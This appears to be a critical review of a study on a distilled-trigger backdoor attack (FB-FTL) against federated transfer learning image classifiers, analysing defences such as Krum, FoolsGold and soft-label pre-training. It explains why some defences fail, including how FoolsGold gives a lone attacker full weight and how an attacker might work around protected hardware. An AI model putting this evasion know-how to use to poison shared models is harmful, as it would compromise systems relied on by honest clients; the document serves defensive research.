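$$\text{ASR}_{\text{valid}}=\frac{\text{images that people label correctly and the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{images that people label correctly}}$$

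Arazzi and colleagues report no such test.

One objection to the basic version is that the picture no longer shows a dog. The blended versions avoid this by keeping the dog recognisable, but they strengthen the objection that no backdoor was needed, because a faint, optimised change that makes the network classify a recognisable dog as a bird fits the standard description of an adversarial example.

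### Why inspecting the data cannot settle it

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, it is impossible to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. Suppose 1% of the photographs labelled "bird" contain a certain texture. An attacker may have added it, or one species of bird may have it naturally. If the pixels and labels are the same in both cases, no procedure that examines only the dataset can tell which is true.

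The argument matters more in practice for a distilled trigger than for a yellow square, because the distilled trigger's features come from the target class, whereas few people would mistake a yellow square for part of a speed-limit sign. Whether the model has a backdoor then depends on how it came to respond to those features, and finding that out requires comparing it with a model that had a different training history.

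The two kinds of attack can also work together. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) optimised altered inputs and poisoned models jointly and found that each made the other more effective. Arazzi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a federated model open to evasion attacks, which alter inputs without poisoning anything, is also open to backdoors. So a trigger can be partly an adversarial patch and partly a backdoor, and the important question is how much of its effect comes from each.

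For FB-FTL, measuring them would take little work. The attacker optimises the trigger on the pre-trained model, before any federated training, so measuring the ASR on that model takes only one more pass over the triggered images. A fuller control would repeat the federated training with ten honest clients and test the same triggers on the resulting model.

A third experiment would separate the two explanations more sharply. The attacker could distil a trigger from birds but label the poisoned images "truck". If the model then classified triggered dogs as trucks, the poisoned labels would have determined the outcome, as in an ordinary backdoor. If it classified them as birds, the distilled features would have determined the outcome despite the training.

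## Detecting and preventing distilled triggers

Which defences can stop FB-FTL depends on how much of its effect comes from poisoning. Rejecting the malicious client's updates removes only what those updates added to the head. If the trigger would also fool an honestly trained model, the defender has to change the pre-trained extractor, check the images that reach the finished model, or limit what clients can see. Arazzi and colleagues say no defences have been designed for federated transfer learning (FTL), so they tested six from other kinds of federated learning. Five of these examine client updates and one changes pre-training.

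### Filtering client updates

In FTL, clients send the server their head weights but keep their images private. The five update defences search those weights for signs of an attacker. They need each client's update separately, so they conflict with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides individual updates from the server.

**Krum** comes from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. It assumes that honest updates cluster around the true gradient and that malicious ones lie further out. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it gives each update $V_i$ the score

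$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this update points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient. For ten clients and one attacker, their proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. The guarantee protects learning in general but does not rule out a backdoor. An FB-FTL client trains on 99% clean images, so its update may point in roughly the right direction too.

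*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses **Trimmed Mean**, which discards the largest and smallest values that clients sent for each weight and averages the rest. In the version that Arazzi and colleagues used, the server knows how many clients are malicious and discards that many values, starting with those furthest from the median. If nine honest clients send values between 0.08 and 0.12, the server discards a malicious value of 0.5 but probably keeps one of 0.11. Yin and colleagues warn that such moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

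They also proved a limit that applies to every aggregation rule. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

where $K$ clients hold $N$ examples each and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients are malicious. The first term is the attackers' unavoidable influence, and the second is ordinary sampling error. In FB-FTL's standard CIFAR-10 set-up, with ten clients, 2,500 images each and one attacker, the terms are 0.002 and about 0.006, ignoring constants. The heads in FTL have several layers and do not satisfy the assumption, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that a good rule leaves an attacker little room, but a trigger that already brings most images close to the target class needs little.

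FLAME clusters the clients' updates by cosine similarity and keeps the largest cluster, which must contain at least half of the clients. It then limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise to neutralise any backdoor that got through. The method assumes that malicious clients are a minority whose updates point in a different direction from the others.

CrowdGuard looks for poisoned models by analysing their hidden layers with several statistical tests. It relies on backdoors causing abnormal behaviour in those layers. It probably has less to analyse in FTL, because every client has the same frozen extractor and only the head's layers can differ.

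*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defense against an attacker who controls several clients. It makes nearly the opposite assumption to Krum. Because the attacker's clients pursue the same goal, their updates should resemble each other more than the updates of honest clients with different data do. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar.

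### How the filters fared

On CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN, the defences mostly left FB-FTL's attack success rate (ASR) unchanged. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, every defence except FoolsGold lowered the ASR, but it stayed above 50% when the trigger was large. FoolsGold raised the ASR on all four datasets, and Arazzi and colleagues saw a similar effect with CrowdGuard.

They attribute the GTSRB result to its 43 similar classes, which they argue make honest updates vary less, so even a slightly unusual malicious update stands out. Another explanation, compatible with theirs, is that filtering out poison matters more on GTSRB because it was the only one of the four datasets on which extra malicious clients made much difference.

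### Why FoolsGold helps the attacker

Arazzi and colleagues explain the FoolsGold result in two conflicting ways. They first say that FoolsGold preserves updates close to the average and penalises outliers, and that FB-FTL's updates are not penalised because the trigger contains general features of the target class. Later they say that the malicious updates are unique outliers, and that FoolsGold wrongly treats the agreement among honest clients as a coordinated attack.

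Their plot of client weights supports the second explanation. The malicious clients kept the maximum weight of 1 throughout training, while the honest clients' weights fell sharply. The first explanation also reverses FoolsGold's rule, which penalises similarity.

The calculation in FoolsGold shows how this can happen. Let $H_i$ be the sum of all updates that client $i$ has sent so far. FoolsGold finds the client's greatest similarity to any other client and subtracts it from 1:

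$$a_i=1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

It divides these values by the largest of them, so that at least one client has a value of 1. The final weight is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}+0.5$$

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Suppose that nine honest clients have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and that a lone attacker has a similarity of 0.85 to each of them:

| | Honest client | Attacker |
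|---|---|---|
| Greatest similarity to another client | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| After subtracting from 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| After dividing by the largest value | 0.33 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 1 |

The attacker's update is close to the honest ones, but it gets all the weight because it is the least typical. (The example omits a correction meant to protect honest clients, but including it would not change the final weights here.) An update can therefore be near the average and still stand out from the rest, which partly reconciles the two explanations.

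This calculation does not depend on distillation. Fung and colleagues said from the start that a single attacker would not show the similarity that FoolsGold detects, and in their tests the defence performed worst against one malicious client. They recommended combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that discards the most distant updates and averages the rest. Arazzi and colleagues tested FoolsGold and Krum separately but not together.

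They do not say how many malicious clients the weight plot shows. Their description mentions "attackers", but the standard set-up has only one. FoolsGold's rule would give a single attacker full weight, but it would be surprising if several clients working towards the same target class kept theirs. Fung and colleagues tested groups of five attackers, and FoolsGold kept the attack rate below 1% even when the honest clients all had similar data. For several FB-FTL clients to keep full weight, the triggers would have to make the clients' updates unusually different from each other.

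### Outliers that Krum should have removed

The weight plot makes the results with Krum harder to explain. If the malicious update is the least typical, Krum should almost never select it and Multi-Krum should discard it, so the head should train almost entirely on honest updates. On three datasets, however, the trigger worked about as well as before.

FB-FTL's updates may not stand out by distance, which Krum measures, whereas FoolsGold compares the directions of updates added up over many rounds. Or Krum may have removed the poison and the trigger worked without it, which would fit the other signs that FB-FTL works largely as an adversarial patch on these datasets. Publishing how often Krum selected the malicious client would help decide between these explanations.

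*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) divides defences against federated backdoors into two types and recommends combining them. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work against attacks that change the updates a lot, while methods that remove a backdoor from the model work against attacks that change them only slightly. For FB-FTL, removal methods may have little to remove, and those that change only the head would leave the extractor's response to the trigger intact, as further honest training did.

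### Softening the labels in pre-training

The sixth defence changes the extractor itself. KDk, which Arazzi and colleagues took from a different form of federated learning, replaces the usual labels during pre-training with less certain ones. A "teacher" network trained on ImageNet picks the $k$ most likely classes for each image. The true class then gives up a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability:

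$$y_{\text{true}}=1-\varepsilon,\qquad y_{\text{similar}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}$$

With $k=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, a photograph of a bird might have the label "70% bird, 15% plane, 15% deer".

A network trained on ordinary labels has to give "plane" a probability near zero for every bird, so it learns features that separate the two classes. Softer labels reduce this pressure, and the features of similar classes stay closer together. The trigger then picks up features that also support "plane" when the attacker matches the gradients of bird images, and matching a single class does not penalise this overlap.

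In the preprint, Arazzi and colleagues used the strongest settings that did not noticeably reduce accuracy:

| Dataset | $k$ | $\varepsilon$ | ASR without KDk | ASR with KDk | Clean accuracy without KDk | Clean accuracy with KDk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.45 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 3 | 0.40 | 73.3% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| SVHN | 3 | 0.30 | 72.1% | 32.2% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
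| GTSRB | 5 | 0.60 | 86.5% | 82.2% | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Only the drop on SVHN is clearly larger than the measurement error if each rate comes from about 90 images, as the published figures suggest. SVHN also had the smallest $\varepsilon$, so the amount of blurring alone cannot explain why KDk worked so much better there. Arazzi and colleagues argue that soft labels teach the model to give more weight to the neighbouring digits in the background, which remain visible when a trigger covers the main digit. Digits may also share so many strokes that a little blurring is enough to mix them up. The teacher's role is unclear, since ImageNet is not a dataset of digits and Arazzi and colleagues do not explain how the teacher ranked them.

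The journal version varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.6. On SVHN, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the ASR from 61% to 32%, while accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 93%. This result runs against Arazzi and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is difficult to suppress without losing much accuracy. Both SVHN accuracies are higher than the 90.0% in their main results for an unattacked model. Either the two experiments used different settings or the softer labels improved the model, possibly by reducing overfitting.

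KDk is the most promising of the six defences, and Arazzi and colleagues suggest developing a version of it specifically for FTL. It acts on the features that the trigger depends on, so it could work even if the attack needs no poison, unlike a filter on updates. An attacker could try to get around it by training a separate extractor on the public images and their ordinary labels, then distilling the trigger from that extractor. This would work only if the trigger transferred to the softened extractor, and nobody has tested whether it does.

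### Searching the finished model for a trigger

Arazzi and colleagues did not test any method that searches a finished model for a backdoor or checks individual inputs. The likely performance of three well-known methods therefore has to be inferred from the assumptions each one makes.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $y$, it looks for the smallest mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that together turn images of other classes into $y$:

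$$\min_{m,t}\;\sum_x -\log p_y\big(x\odot(1-m)+t\odot m\big)+\lambda\sum_u m(u)$$

The last term sums the mask over all positions $u$. In a model with a patch backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough to make the model predict the target class, while every other class needs a much larger pattern. The method therefore looks for unusually small masks. It divides each mask's distance from the median mask size by 1.48 times the median of all such distances, and flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and the result is above 2.

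Suppose nine ordinary classes need masks of 60, 62, 64 and so on up to 76 pixels. If the tenth class has a nine-pixel patch backdoor, its score is about 7.8, and the method flags it. If the tenth class needs 55 pixels, its score is 1.6, and it passes. These sizes are invented, but FB-FTL should be closer to the second case. Its trigger covers a large region that moves from image to image, and it uses features that a clean model also classifies as birds. The smallest mask should therefore barely change, because the poisoning barely changes the model.

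Neural Cleanse is more likely to detect the backdoor on GTSRB when many clients are malicious, because the poison seems to change the model more in that setting. It would also work better if FB-FTL used the same pattern in all its poisoned images, because the head could then learn that pattern as a shortcut.

Symmetric feature differencing should fail more completely. It is designed to avoid the false alarms that methods like Neural Cleanse can raise when two classes are so similar that a small change turns one into the other. It compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely agree, it treats the trigger as a natural difference and judges the model clean. FB-FTL optimises its trigger to produce the target class's features, so a successful trigger should pass as natural. That judgement may even be correct,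 because a planted trigger is hard to separate from a natural feature.

### Checking individual images

In FTL, the server cannot check individual training images because it does not have the clients' data. The natural point for such a check is therefore after training, before the finished model classifies a submitted image.

Cognitive Distillation, which is unrelated to dataset distillation despite its name, works on one image at a time. It finds the smallest part of the image that is enough to reproduce the model's output when noise replaces everything else. For an image with a patch trigger, that part is little more than the patch, while for a clean image it is usually larger. The method flags images for which this part is unusually small.

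This approach does not require the trigger to look the same in every image, so the changing position and shape of FB-FTL's trigger are no obstacle. FB-FTL's saliency maps are somewhat encouraging, because the important region was more concentrated in the triggered images than in the originals. Gradient matching can also favour exaggerated features, and if it does, part of the trigger might be enough to produce the target label. But a trigger that covers most of a dog could need as large a pattern to produce that label as a real bird does. The blended triggers would probably be harder to find because the model may need many of their faint changes to the image at once.

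The basic trigger's size and visibility should make it easier to detect with simpler checks, such as outlier detectors. The blended version is meant to evade these checks, but Arazzi and colleagues did not test an outlier detector. The blended version's lower LPIPS values do not show that it would evade one, because LPIPS compares an altered image with its original, which a defender normally does not have.

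A detector that examines only the direction of an image's features might miss the trigger, since gradient matching makes that direction resemble the target class. The length of the feature vector could be more revealing, because the cosine loss doesn't keep it within the normal range. Pixel statistics could also reveal a region that began as noise, at least in the basic version.

A second classifier with a different architecture might provide another check. The attacker fits the trigger to one extractor, and patterns fitted to one network often affect another less. If the first network labels an image "bird" and the second labels it "dog", the system could flag the image for human review. The two networks would also disagree about some clean images, especially on a dataset like CINIC-10, where the FTL model's accuracy is only about 71%.

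### Changing what the attacker can see

FB-FTL needs access to the extractor, its gradients and images of the target class. Arazzi and colleagues mention three measures that could restrict this access: extracting features on the server, running the model in protected hardware, and using public data that differs from the private data. They think the first two could make the attack much less effective, but they tested none of the three.

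If the extractor ran on the server, clients could not compute gradients through it, but they would have to send the server their private images or some encoded form of them. Clients use federated learning to keep those images private, so this arrangement suits users who query a finished model better than hospitals that train one together.

Protected hardware avoids that problem by keeping the model on the client's device but out of the client's reach. How much it helps depends on what leaves the protected area. A client that receives the extracted features can still estimate how each pixel affects them by changing one value at a time. A trigger of 157 pixels, about 15% of a CIFAR-10 image, has 471 colour values, so one optimisation step for one photograph would take 472 passes through the extractor, which is slow but feasible. Hiding the features would require training the head inside the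 protected area too, because the head needs them as input. The head's gradients would also have to stay hidden, since the gradient of a linear layer for one image reveals the direction of that image's features.

Even then, an attacker with the public dataset could train a substitute extractor. To make this harder, the server could withhold the dataset and send only the covariance matrix that the CORAL loss requires, updating it whenever the head changes. Photographs of birds and traffic signs are easy to find elsewhere, so withholding the dataset should work better for specialised medical images.

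A mismatch between the public and private data would also make the attack harder. The trigger would carry features of the target class as it appears in the public data, which might not match what the clients' head learns from private images. If the public data lacked the class, the extractor might not have learned its distinctive features. But honest clients depend on the same extractor, so a mismatch large enough to spoil the trigger could also lower the model's accuracy. Many real deployments will have some mismatch anyway, and FB-FTL may be weaker there than in the published experiments.
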